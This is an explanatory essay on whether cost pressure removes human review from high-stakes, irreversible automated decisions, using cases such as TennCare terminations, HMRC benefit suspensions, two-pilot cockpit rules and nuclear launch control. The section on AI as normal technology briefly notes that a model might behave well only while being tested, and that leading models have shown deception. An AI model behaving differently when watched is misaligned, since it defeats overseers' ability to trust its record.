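# Does cost pressure remove human review from high-stakes, irreversible decisions?

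## When checking a machine's decision is worth the cost

Human review of automated decisions means that a person checks them before they take effect. When a phone changes "teh" to "the", no one needs to review the change first, because the writer can see a wrong correction and retype the word. But a computer can also end a family's health insurance. Tennessee runs TennCare, its branch of Medicaid (the US public health insurance for people on low incomes), through an eligibility system that can decide who qualifies without human intervention. In *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee found that TennCare merged DiJuana Davis's file with another family's while moving its records into this system in 2019. Letters asking Davis for information went to the wrong address, and when no reply came, the system cancelled cover for her and her five children.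 She found out three days later, when she telephoned, and could not have an operation that TennCare had already approved.

Such errors still happen. Pradhan, Liss and Wells (2026) reported in *'I just wanted to give up'* that Michigan denied Medicaid to an eligible former bank manager in 2025 because of an error with its benefits system, and took months to reverse the denial.

Checking takes time and money, so no organisation checks everything. The question is whether organisations skip checks only on things like spelling corrections, or also on decisions like the one about Davis, where an error is grave and hard to repair.

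### Review, stakes and irreversibility

A person reviews a machine's decision if they examine it while they can still change it, and delegates the decision if they let it take effect without review. The stakes of a decision, L, are the loss if the decision is wrong and nobody corrects it. A decision is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, or if undoing them costs nearly as much as the loss itself.

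High stakes and irreversibility often occur together, but either can occur alone. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a way to hand tasks to AI agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as email or payment software. It lists the severity of failure and the reversibility of effects as separate traits of a task. Sending an email to an outsider is one of its examples of an irreversible act, while drafting one is reversible. Emailing an outsider a thank-you note with a typo is therefore irreversible, but it does almost no harm.

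Some high-stakes decisions, by contrast, are largely reversible. In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, suspended child benefit payments to 23,794 claimants because travel records suggested that they had left the country. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (National Audit Office, 2026) found that 59% of them were eligible. Some families described hardship from the sudden loss of income, but HMRC could reinstate and backdate the payments.

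Reversing a decision on paper may not undo its effects. The Tennessee system also wrongly cut off Carlissa Caudill, who has advanced lung disease. TennCare restored her cover after two months and backdated it to close the gap, but the US District Court recorded that she had avoided treatment her doctor wanted her to have during those months because she could not pay for it.

The value of checking a decision in advance depends on whether the decision can be reversed. If it can, an organisation can skip the check, wait for complaints and repair the errors, so checking first avoids only the cost of the repair and the harm done in the meantime. If the decision is irreversible, a check before it takes effect is the last chance for a person to prevent an error in that case.

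### The basic rule

Four quantities settle whether a review pays for itself. Let c be the cost of one review, p the chance that the machine errs, d the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and L the stakes. Without review, the expected loss is p × L. With review, the organisation pays c and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, which cost p × (1 − d) × L on average. Review is the cheaper course when

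c + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L,

which simplifies to

p × d × L > c.

Dividing by p × d gives the review threshold, c / (p × d). Review saves more than it costs when the stakes are above this threshold. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) proves an equivalent condition for software that reads invoices and bank statements, and concludes that no single confidence cut-off can be right for every field on a document.

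Suppose a review costs $50, the machine errs in 1% of cases and the reviewer catches half of the errors. Reviewing 10,000 decisions then costs $500,000 and catches 50 of the machine's 100 errors, so the organisation pays $10,000 for each error it catches, which equals $50 / (0.01 × 0.5). Review is worth the cost only when an error costs more than this threshold, so it is a very good bargain if an error costs $100,000 but a bad one if it costs $2,000.

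The idea is much older than AI. With a perfect reviewer (d = 1), the rule simplifies to reviewing whenever p exceeds c / L. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) traces this form to Murphy's 1977 cost-loss model. W. Edwards Deming gave factories the same threshold in 1986, advising them to inspect every incoming part if the defective fraction exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a bad one.

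One can also fix the costs of a check and of a missed error, then solve for the error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI model reviewed drafts by another AI model. Under the instructions, a full check took 27 minutes and a missed error wasted 10 hours, so a full check saved time on average once the error rate passed 27/600, or 4.5%. The reviewing model almost always checked either everything or nothing, and it switched between the two near that break-even rate. At a 5% error rate, where checking everything and checking nothing had nearly the same expected loss of time, it checked every line in 54% of reviews. This all-or-nothing approach was a mistake, since partial checks had some value in this set-up. The experiment is not direct evidence about people.

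In practice, the inputs take work to find. By Lonkar's formula, showing with 95% confidence that a machine errs in at most 1% of cases takes 299 independent test cases with no errors, and showing the same for 0.1% takes about 2,995. The cost of a review also depends heavily on how the organisation arranges it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated two ways of checking US food-benefit cases. Reviewers either looked only at cases chosen by risk or also checked errors that AI had flagged. The risk-only method cost a median of 8.0 times as much as the combined one when a flag took two and a half minutes to check, and 4.2 times as much when it took ten.

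L can also differ between the two directions of error. Before the pandemic, TennCare handled about 300,000 renewals and re-checks of eligibility a month, and reviewing them all at an illustrative $50 each would cost $15 million a month. But a state could review only the terminations, because a wrongful termination can deprive a patient of an operation, while a wrongful renewal costs the programme some money. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that, in general, the threshold for review depends on which answer the machine gave. It also shows that an organisation with a fixed number of reviews should use them where the expected saving is largest, so that each further review saves no more than the one before it.

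### The assumptions behind the rule

The arithmetic leads to the right choice only under five conditions.

The party that chooses whether to review must bear the whole loss, or it will use a value for L that is smaller than the loss people suffer. Davis bore the loss of going without the operation, and HMRC had paid its claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation by April 2026.

People can review a decision only if they have time. *Queue & AI* (2026) counts the delay to waiting work as part of the cost of each review, so a draft worth checking on a quiet day may not be worth checking when there is a queue. Sometimes there is no time for review at all. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, give the example of a car's emergency braking, which is over before a person could correct it.

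Reviewers sometimes change correct decisions into wrong ones. The term d does not account for this, because it covers only the errors they miss. In the worked example, review prevents a loss in 0.5% of cases. If a reviewer wrongly changed slightly more than 0.5% of the machine's correct decisions, at the same loss each time, review would do more harm than good even if it were free. People do make such mistakes. The Tennessee ruling attributes some wrongful terminations to software and others to staff, including a worker who in 2023 cut off a paralysed man who depended on 11 hours of nursing a day.

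An organisation needs to know the stakes in advance to judge whether a check is worth its cost, and HMRC misjudged them. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff looked for signs of continuing UK employment before anyone suspended a payment, and this check removed 12% of the matches. For the wider rollout, HMRC could not get those staff in time and judged the check too complicated for the temporary workers it used instead, so it moved the check to the end of the process. A written answer published by the UK Parliament (2025) gave the purpose as "to streamline the process". HMRC had expected eligible claimants to face a small administrative burden, but many lost their income without warning and received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. When HMRC brought back a simpler version of the check that autumn, it led to the automatic reinstatement of 5,327 payments, about 22% of those suspended.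 HMRC told the National Audit Office that its staff, not an automated process, decided to suspend payments, so the case shows an organisation misjudging the stakes and dropping a skilled check while keeping a less skilled human step.

Finally, the rule works only if decisions can be judged one at a time. Suppose a firm makes a thousand payments of $5,000 each, all below the $10,000 threshold. If errors are random, about ten payments go wrong, and the firm can absorb the $50,000 loss. If a single fault can affect all thousand at once, the average loss may be no higher, but the firm could lose $5 million, which could ruin it. The rule misses this risk because it is based only on average losses. It also leaves out what reviewers can learn from one case that applies to others. A person who had found the merged file behind Davis's case might have looked for more.

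Review is worth its cost when p × d × L exceeds c. People can accept this whether they expect large losses to keep humans on consequential decisions or expect cost pressure to remove them. At stakes of $10 million, the reviewer in the worked example saves an expected $50,000 for $50. A much more reliable machine would raise the stakes needed to justify review, but at $10 million review would still save far more than it costs. The two sides disagree about the formula's assumptions, above all whether they hold where the stakes are highest.

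### Reviewing a decision and overseeing a system

An organisation that stops reviewing decisions may still have control, because review is only one form of oversight. Oversight covers all human control over a system, including limits built into its design, monitoring, audits and the power to shut it down. Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, give the example of a radiologist who overrides a wrong result from a diagnostic system and also reports the pattern of errors to those responsible for the system as a whole. The override corrects one patient's diagnosis, and the report may improve many later ones.

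Baum and Laux distinguish two roles for a human reviewer by what happens if the person does nothing. The person is a gate if the decision cannot go ahead without them, and a switch if it goes ahead unless they step in. A system that waits for a person's approval has a gate, while one that gives a person thirty seconds to object has a switch. The two can look similar on a screen, but if the person is busy or asleep, the first stops and the second carries on. Baum and Laux use the word "oversight" only for the switch, a narrower usage than the one above. A gate is not always the better protection, because a person can satisfy the requirement by clicking "approve" without thinking, and so catch no errors.

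*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends matching the form of oversight to the stakes. A person would approve each decision that exceeds a set value or affects vulnerable people, and other decisions would get looser monitoring.

How well monitoring protects people depends on whether the decisions can be reversed. HMRC's monitoring worked, but slowly. Calls from claimants rose in early October 2025, by the middle of the month HMRC knew it had to act, and at the end of the month it stopped opening new cases. It still opened 5,240 in the week beginning 20 October. Because HMRC could pay the money back, the eligible families among them lost weeks of income rather than the benefit itself. When a decision is irreversible, monitoring that takes two weeks to stop it protects only the people whose cases have not yet come up.

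## The case that large losses keep people on consequential decisions

A $50 review that saves an expected $50,000 is easy to justify. One view of automation is that organisations will mostly get this calculation right because they would suffer from getting it wrong. They would let machines correct spelling but keep people on any decision that could ruin them. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest version of this view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do so, and they expect people and organisations to keep most of the control over AI as it spreads.

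### How a system gets consequential work

The argument starts from a claim central to Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it. A model's mistakes hurt nobody in a laboratory, but they can hurt a patient once a hospital acts on its output. Before a new capability reaches a patient, product designers, managers and regulators can each refuse it or attach conditions. Many of these limits lie outside the AI system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

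Adoption is also slow where errors are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor give safety as a major reason, because a complex model's failures are hard to foresee. Their example is a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had been "predicting" sepsis that doctors were already treating.

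This evidence concerns the kind of software organisations use, not whether a person checks it. An old formula can decide a case without review as easily as a new model can. The Tennessee system cut off Davis's family after merging two files, an error that can happen without advanced AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a system must do well in minor work before anyone trusts it with major work. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it more power. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, partly because safety limited how fast real-world testing could expand from one round to the next.

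Success in minor work is weaker evidence than it seems when serious errors are rare. Under Lonkar's formula, a firm needs more test cases to prove a lower error rate, and a decision that could cost $10 million may call for a very low rate. Conditions can also change after a trial, as they did when HMRC went from its pilot to the national rollout without the experienced staff.

A system might also behave well only while people are testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI to catch it. If those methods fail, though, a good record in minor work would be weak evidence of how the system will behave in major work.

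The last step in the argument is that reckless firms do worse in the market. "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense," Narayanan and Kapoor write, citing robotaxi firms, where the more careful ones have done better. George Lee of Goldman Sachs told Axios in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) that the bank uses human checkers, especially for sensitive work, because the technology is probabilistic. This is what the theory predicts, though it is only one executive's account.

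Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that markets always work this way. Steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers competed by neglecting safety, because they could leave other people to bear the cost of accidents, until regulators made them pay. Social media companies have arguably neglected safety for longer, because it is very hard to show that a feed caused a particular harm. Large losses therefore restrain a firm only if others can trace the harm to it and make it pay. Both are far easier after a car crash than after a wrongly refused benefit, where the victim may never learn what went wrong.

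### Control without approving every decision

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the conclusion that a person will approve every consequential decision. They think that in most settings, requiring a person to approve each action destroys most of the benefit of automation, so either the person becomes a rubber stamp or the firm loses to a competitor with a less safe system. Here they concede a good deal to those who expect cost pressure to remove reviewers.

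Narayanan and Kapoor rely instead on other controls. An organisation can give a system access only to the data and tools its task requires. It can add a circuit breaker, which stops the system automatically when some measure passes a set limit. Stock exchanges added new circuit breakers after the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. An organisation can also make actions reversible by design, or have the system pass risky and uncertain cases to a person. Audits and monitoring then catch some of the remaining problems. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn lawmakers against assuming that a system has no oversight just because it acts without case-by-case approval.

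Audits come too late for irreversible decisions, so those decisions depend on the other controls. Passing risky cases to a person comes closest to the basic rule, because it reserves review for the cases where p × L is high. But someone or something has to recognise those cases. Tennessee's system treated Davis as someone who had not answered her letters, and a filter that looked for unusual cases might well have failed to flag her case.

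Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge limits to the argument. Their 2025 essay leaves out military AI. In a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they add that an attacker does not have to go through the slow process by which organisations adopt technology. Against attackers they rely on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. For example, they propose that hospitals and power grids use AI to find their own weaknesses, and that suppliers screen orders for synthetic biology more closely. Resilience helps less when people cannot repair the damage, such as when a patient dies while a hospital's computers are down after an attack.

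### The value of waiting

Trying a system on minor work first provides information about it while its mistakes do little harm. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why such information matters most before an irreversible choice, such as developing a natural area that nobody could later restore. Comparing average costs and benefits makes people act too soon, because it ignores what they could learn by waiting. Arrow and Fisher used the term quasi-option value for what this comparison leaves out. It is the gain from being able to use new information, which a person loses by making an irreversible choice before that information arrives.

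Suppose a hospital uses software to read scans and employs a team to check the results. Dropping the team would save $2 million a year. There is a 50% chance that the software is reliable, in which case the hospital would keep the whole saving. Otherwise, missed diagnoses would cost $3.5 million a year, leaving the hospital $1.5 million a year worse off. The hospital is planning for two years and could not rebuild the team in that time.

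If the hospital drops the team now, it gains $4 million over two years or loses $3 million, with equal probability. On average it gains $0.5 million, so dropping the team looks worthwhile.

If the hospital waits a year, it saves nothing in the first year but can compare the software's readings with the team's. Suppose the comparison shows whether the software is reliable. The hospital then drops the team only if the software is reliable, so it has a 50% chance of saving $2 million in the second year. The average gain is $1 million, twice the gain from acting now.

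| Choice | Average gain over two years |
|---|---|
| Drop the team now, with no way back | $0.5 million |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then drop the team | $0.25 million |
| Wait a year, learn whether the software is reliable, then choose | $1 million |
| Drop the team now, learn, and rebuild it free of charge if needed | $1.25 million |

The quasi-option value is the difference between waiting with and without learning, which is $0.75 million. By waiting, the hospital gives up an average gain of $0.25 million in the first year, but the information is worth more than that, so it should wait. This conclusion depends on the decision being irreversible. As the last row shows, if the hospital could rebuild the team at no cost, it should act at once and correct any mistake later. The example compares only averages, so it doesn't assume that the hospital is risk-averse.

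The same reasoning applies to a single case. Before ending a family's insurance, an agency could wait a week and phone them. Waiting and calling cost little if the family is ineligible, and the call could have revealed the wrong address in Davis's case.

The argument depends on three assumptions that may not hold. The first is that waiting brings information, but if the errors are rare, a year of comparison may reveal almost nothing. The second is that waiting keeps both choices open, which it does not do for a patient whose tumour is growing. The third is that the hospital bears the cost of the missed diagnoses. If the $3.5 million fell entirely on patients, the hospital would save $2 million a year whether or not the software worked, so it would have no financial reason to find out.

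### Two pilots in the cockpit

The view predicts that organisations will keep people on dangerous work even when they could save money by removing them. In airline cockpits, EU rules require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet and of any other commercial aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats, according to EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator. This shows that people will pay for a human check, although the second pilot's job is broader than reviewing a machine's decisions because it includes checking the first pilot as well as the autopilot.

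Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, so that long-haul flights would need fewer pilots. EASA commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) drew on interviews with industry, a large survey and two simulator experiments, and concluded in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that nobody can currently demonstrate equal safety.

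In a simulation study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a fellow pilot was unable to fly. The cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors that the researchers examined could not match a colleague, who can see a pilot sweating and ask what is wrong. A sleeping pilot is a poor reserve because grogginess can last up to 35 minutes after waking. In one experiment, newly woken pilots were told to stay out of decisions for a fixed time, and most participants found the rule hard to follow.

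A pilot alone also has nobody to catch their errors. In one simulated flight, the pilot made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport, and nobody corrected it until the second pilot returned. The results were better for the proposal in another experiment, where crews handled an engine fire just as well when one pilot had woken less than three minutes earlier, although few people took part.

EASA's test is stricter than the basic rule, p × d × L > c, under which a large enough saving could justify a small increase in risk. EASA requires a smaller crew to be equally safe, however much money it would save, and whoever wants to remove the second pilot must prove that it is. The law therefore keeps the second pilot in place, and it is this strict because so much is at stake.

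The law also gives airlines less reason to remove the second pilot. Rutten and colleagues expected airlines to pay for new equipment and training but save nothing unless regulators also let pilots work longer hours. Airlines have therefore not had to choose between a large saving and a second pilot, and nobody knows which they would pick.

Unions want to keep two pilots on every flight. ECA, the European pilots' association, has argued that flight safety tends to suffer when economic gain is the primary goal. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) announced in *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* (2026) that it was joining the pilots' campaign. Sara Nelson, who chairs its aviation section, called smaller crews "cost-cutting dressed up as progress". The head of the largest US pilots' union said that passengers would not accept them. Unions have jobs to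 protect as well as passengers, but EASA's study gives technical reasons for keeping two pilots that don't depend on the unions' arguments. Union pressure and public trust would matter more if those technical reasons no longer applied.

They could go away. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that EASA was moving towards specific requirements for AI in aviation. The agency now plans to develop advanced cockpit technology within two-pilot flights, and says experience there may one day support new ways of operating. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this process, in which a system is shown to work where a failure does less harm. It protects the second pilot only until the evidence is good enough.

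Cockpit crews have shrunk before, as better instruments and automation replaced the flight engineers on many 1950s airliners and the navigators on some. A crash was no less deadly when those jobs disappeared, so high stakes did not guarantee a particular crew size.

Regulators can also reconsider a decision within weeks. *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had ended an arrangement that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation jets, citing safety concerns and widespread breaches of its conditions. A month later, the head of the FAA backed looking for another way to allow single-pilot flights, according to *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026).

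### The decision to use nuclear weapons

Few decisions are as destructive or as irreversible as launching a nuclear weapon. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before.

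The basic rule easily explains their position. Suppose that keeping people in charge of the launch decision costs $1 billion a year, a mistaken launch would cost $100 trillion, and people would stop half of the machine's errors. Human control is worth its cost if the machine has more than a 1 in 50,000 chance of ordering a mistaken launch in a year. Few governments would trust a machine to be safer than that. The leaders would also suffer the consequences themselves, unlike an agency that cuts off a stranger's insurance.

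Biden and Xi's statement that they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons is poor evidence that high stakes keep people on decisions despite cost pressure, because there was little cost pressure in this case. Sullivan said that neither country had been about to hand over control (Free Malaysia Today, *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons*, 2024). The salaries of the people involved are trivial compared with the cost of the weapons. A shortage of time is more likely than cost to push people out of the decision.

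The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, not how far a leader may rely on AI to judge whether an attack is under way. A leader who acts on a false warning is still a human in control. The two governments also have little reason to keep to the statement besides their own interest. No court or union could enforce it, and arms control more broadly has weakened. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. It nevertheless suggests that countries may find it easier to agree on AI in nuclear weapons than on other nuclear questions.

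Two years later the two countries went further, at least in words. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This promise would be much harder to keep than one about nuclear launches, because these decisions are far more numerous and many are urgent. Neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

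### Why hospitals still employ radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because software would read scans better within five years. Hospitals kept hiring radiologists, even though their high salaries give hospitals a strong motive to do without them. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that US radiology programmes were offering a record 1,208 training posts that year, and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average.

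High stakes are part of the reason doctors still make diagnoses. A missed cancer can kill, and the patient's family can often trace the error and sue, so the loss becomes a cost for the hospital too. Narayanan and Kapoor list malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation as overlapping barriers to careless use of AI by doctors. They also cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, often for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier.

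US regulators have let software work alone where a mistake is easier to correct. In 2018 the Food and Drug Administration authorised a system that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes without a doctor interpreting the image. If it finds damage, it refers the patient to a specialist; otherwise, it recommends another test in a year. A specialist can correct a false alarm, and the next test may catch a missed case, although some damage could become permanent in the meantime.

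The number of radiologists is only indirect evidence of whether people review scans. Radiologists also perform procedures and advise other doctors, and doctors may order more scans if software makes each one cheaper to read. A hospital could therefore employ more radiologists than before and still let software clear routine scans without human review.

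## The case that cost pressure reaches consequential decisions too

The review threshold, c / (p × d), is the level of stakes above which a decision is worth reviewing. It rises when machines err less often, reviews cost more, or reviewers miss more errors. People who expect cost pressure to remove human review think all three will happen. Decisions worth reviewing today would then fall below the threshold, including some with very high stakes.

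### How the threshold moves

The earlier worked example, with a $50 review and a machine that errs in 1% of cases, has a threshold of $10,000. If a better machine errs in only 0.01% of cases, the threshold rises to $1 million. The average saving from reviewing a decision with $500,000 at stake then falls from $2,500 to $25, less than the $50 the review costs.

With $10 million at stake, a review still saves $500, so the better machine alone is not enough reason to drop the review. But if the work also takes ten times as long to check, and reviewers who rarely see an error come to miss nine out of ten, the threshold rises to $50 million.

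| Cost of a review | Machine's error rate | Share of errors caught | Review threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1% | 50% | $10,000 |
| $50 | 0.01% | 50% | $1 million |
| $500 | 0.01% | 50% | $10 million |
| $500 | 0.01% | 10% | $50 million |

A better machine at least makes people safer. The $500,000 decision now carries an average loss of $50 without review, compared with $2,500 under the old machine with a reviewer. If c rises or d falls instead, the organisation loses its reason to check while the machine errs as often as before.

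A more reliable machine can still do more harm in total if people use it far more. Naito points out in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) that the number of failures increases whenever the volume of work grows faster than the error rate falls.

### Why reviews may cost more and catch less

According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), the first AI products to spread widely were those whose output a person can check in seconds, such as chat, images and short code. Longer work takes longer to check, and often only an expert can check it.

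More accurate machines do not necessarily make each check quicker. Naito divides a reviewer's work into recognising what kind of statement they are reading, judging it, and responding, for instance by writing a reasoned rejection. Greater accuracy reduces only the work of judging, largely because reviewers check less.

Reviewers can also run out of time if anyone can send them work. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito calculates that if total review work grows by 30% a year, doubling reviewers' capacity once delays the overload by only 2.6 years. One month's surge does not establish such a growth rate, and Naito excludes places like hospitals, where the number of scans depends on the number of patients.

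Some experimental evidence suggests that people check an AI's work less carefully when the AI is better. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* describes an experiment in which Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI of different quality to help them assess résumés. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its advice blindly and made worse decisions than those with the poorer AI.

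Reviewers may also lose the ability to catch errors. *The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a formula for the share of cases that people must work through themselves to keep their skills constant. They learn from cases in which the machine fails, and their skills fade with each case they leave to it. If working through one failure adds ten times as much skill as skipping one case removes, people must work through half of the cases when the machine fails in 10% of them, but 91% when it fails in 1%. For radiologists, the paper puts the share at more than nine in ten. A hospital that had its radiologists read that many cases themselves would give up most of the time that the software saves.

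*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a similar result in a model of natural selection among people. When AI rarely fails, too few people may keep the independent abilities needed to control it. The model is very stylised because only people who do not depend on AI have children during a failure.

### Paying reviewers to stay careful

An organisation cannot easily see how carefully a reviewer reads, so it may pay for results instead. Suppose it pays a bonus for every correct decision, and a careful check takes $5 worth of effort. If the machine errs in 1% of cases and the reviewer can catch half of the errors, careful work raises the chance of a correct decision by half a percentage point. The bonus must then be $1,000 to make the effort worthwhile, and the organisation must pay it for almost every decision, including those where the reviewer did nothing. At an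 error rate of 0.01%, the bonus must be $100,000.

Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. A firm may respond by relying on AI alone and accepting occasional failures, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. It may also delay adopting the AI or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert. The cost of careful reviewers can therefore lead firms to slow automation as well as to remove the reviewers.

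*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves more generally that if pay is proportional to the number of correct decisions, it must grow at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the error rate, to keep reviewers working at a given level of effort. More elaborate schemes that depend only on accuracy also require pay that grows without limit as p falls, though it may grow much more slowly. For reviewers who are indifferent to risk, the proven minimum rises a hundredfold under proportional pay but only doubles under the elaborate schemes when the error rate falls from 1% to 0.01%.

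Yin and colleagues also propose solving this problem by planting errors and paying reviewers for catching them. In the example, the organisation could plant errors in 2% of cases and pay $500 for each one caught. A careful reviewer would catch half of them and so earn an average bonus of $5 per case, however rarely the machine itself failed. The planted errors must look like real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot the tests. When decisions are irreversible, the organisation must also make certain it removes every planted error that a reviewer misses.

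The paradox assumes that reviewers care only about pay and effort, and that an employer can withhold a bonus but cannot fine them. These assumptions fit a temporary worker checking strangers' benefit claims better than they fit a pilot, who has a strong reason to watch the autopilot whatever the airline pays.

### When unchecked delegation suits the worker

Even when managers want AI output checked, workers may not check it, because they decide how they do their jobs. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand or give it to AI, with or without checking the result. The worker weighs the effort against their personal gain from success and loss from failure, which are both usually smaller than the employer's.

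In their numerical example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 more to the employer. A worker who is poor at spotting the AI's errors loses 1.4 units on average by handing over the task unchecked. If doing the task by hand takes 2 units of effort, the worker still gains 0.6 overall. The employer loses 2.6 units and recovers only 0.6 from the saved effort, because it counts 30% of the worker's effort as its own.

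Better AI can make this worse. In the example above, a worker for whom the task takes 1 unit of effort would do it by hand, because handing it to the AI has an expected loss of 1.4. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, the expected loss falls to 0.7 and the worker hands the task over. The employer is then 1 unit worse off than with the less reliable AI.

The switch is also sudden. In the basic model, each extra bit of delegation is worth the same to the worker, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing, and a small change in ability or technology can move the worker from one to the other. An employer watching for a gradual decline in checking might see no decline until checking stopped. The switch is more gradual when Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises with delegation.

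Huang and colleagues use one clinician from a study of chest X-rays to show how real data would fit their model. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with AI, while spending about a third less time on each case with AI. This fits the pattern the model describes, but the difference in accuracy is two X-rays out of 38. An employer that can observe checking can also reward it directly, which in the model leads more workers to check what they delegate.

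### Cheap work and expensive checks

Catalini and colleagues apply the argument to the whole economy. Their model compares two costs with two limits. A machine takes over a task when the cost to automate it is less than w, the wage a firm would otherwise pay. A person checks the result when the cost to verify it is less than B, the most that the firm will spend on checking. This gives four zones of work:

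| | Verification costs less than B | Verification costs more than B |
|---|---|---|
| **Automation costs less than w** | Safe industrial zone: machines do the work and people check it | Runaway risk zone: machines do the work and nobody checks it |
| **Automation costs more than w** | Human artisan zone: people do work that others can afford to check | Pure tacit zone: people do work that is too costly to check |

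The cost to automate a task is its difficulty divided by the available computing power, which here also stands for accumulated knowledge. The cost to verify it is

w × t / S,

where t is the time until the outcome shows whether the work was good, and S is the checker's experience. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, but a bad investment may take years.

Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks worth automating minus the share people can afford to check. This gap can understate the danger because the two groups of tasks may only partly overlap. If 60% of tasks are worth automating, people can afford to check 50%, and 30% are in both groups, the gap is 10 percentage points. But 30% of all tasks are then in the runaway risk zone, where tasks are worth automating but too expensive to check.

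Several results can be proved from these definitions. As computing power grows, the share of tasks worth automating approaches 100%, while the experience of human checkers limits the share that people can afford to check. If automation halves the routine work through which people gain experience, and no training replaces it, experience eventually halves and the cost to verify doubles. A larger checking budget, more practice or faster feedback can raise but never lower the share of tasks that people can afford to check.

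These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions, though. The cost to automate falls towards zero because the formula divides it by computing power. Catalini and colleagues take wages, the checking budget and the growth of computing power as given. They also assume that automation reduces the work juniors learn from. As support, they cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but that is not yet evidence about the quality of later checks.

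The treatment of wages is also inconsistent. In the core model, the wage is fixed, so losing experienced people makes checking more expensive. In a later section, experts' pay rises faster than their skill, so more experience makes checking more expensive. Taken literally, this would mean that losing experience makes checking cheaper.

The formula for the cost to verify is also questionable, because a bank officer can examine a mortgage application in an hour even if the borrower doesn't default for ten years. Catalini and colleagues reply that a firm pays an expert to take responsibility for the outcome as well as to inspect the work. But including the payment for responsibility counts part of the loss from an error as a cost of checking, which makes review seem less worthwhile for decisions whose consequences appear late.

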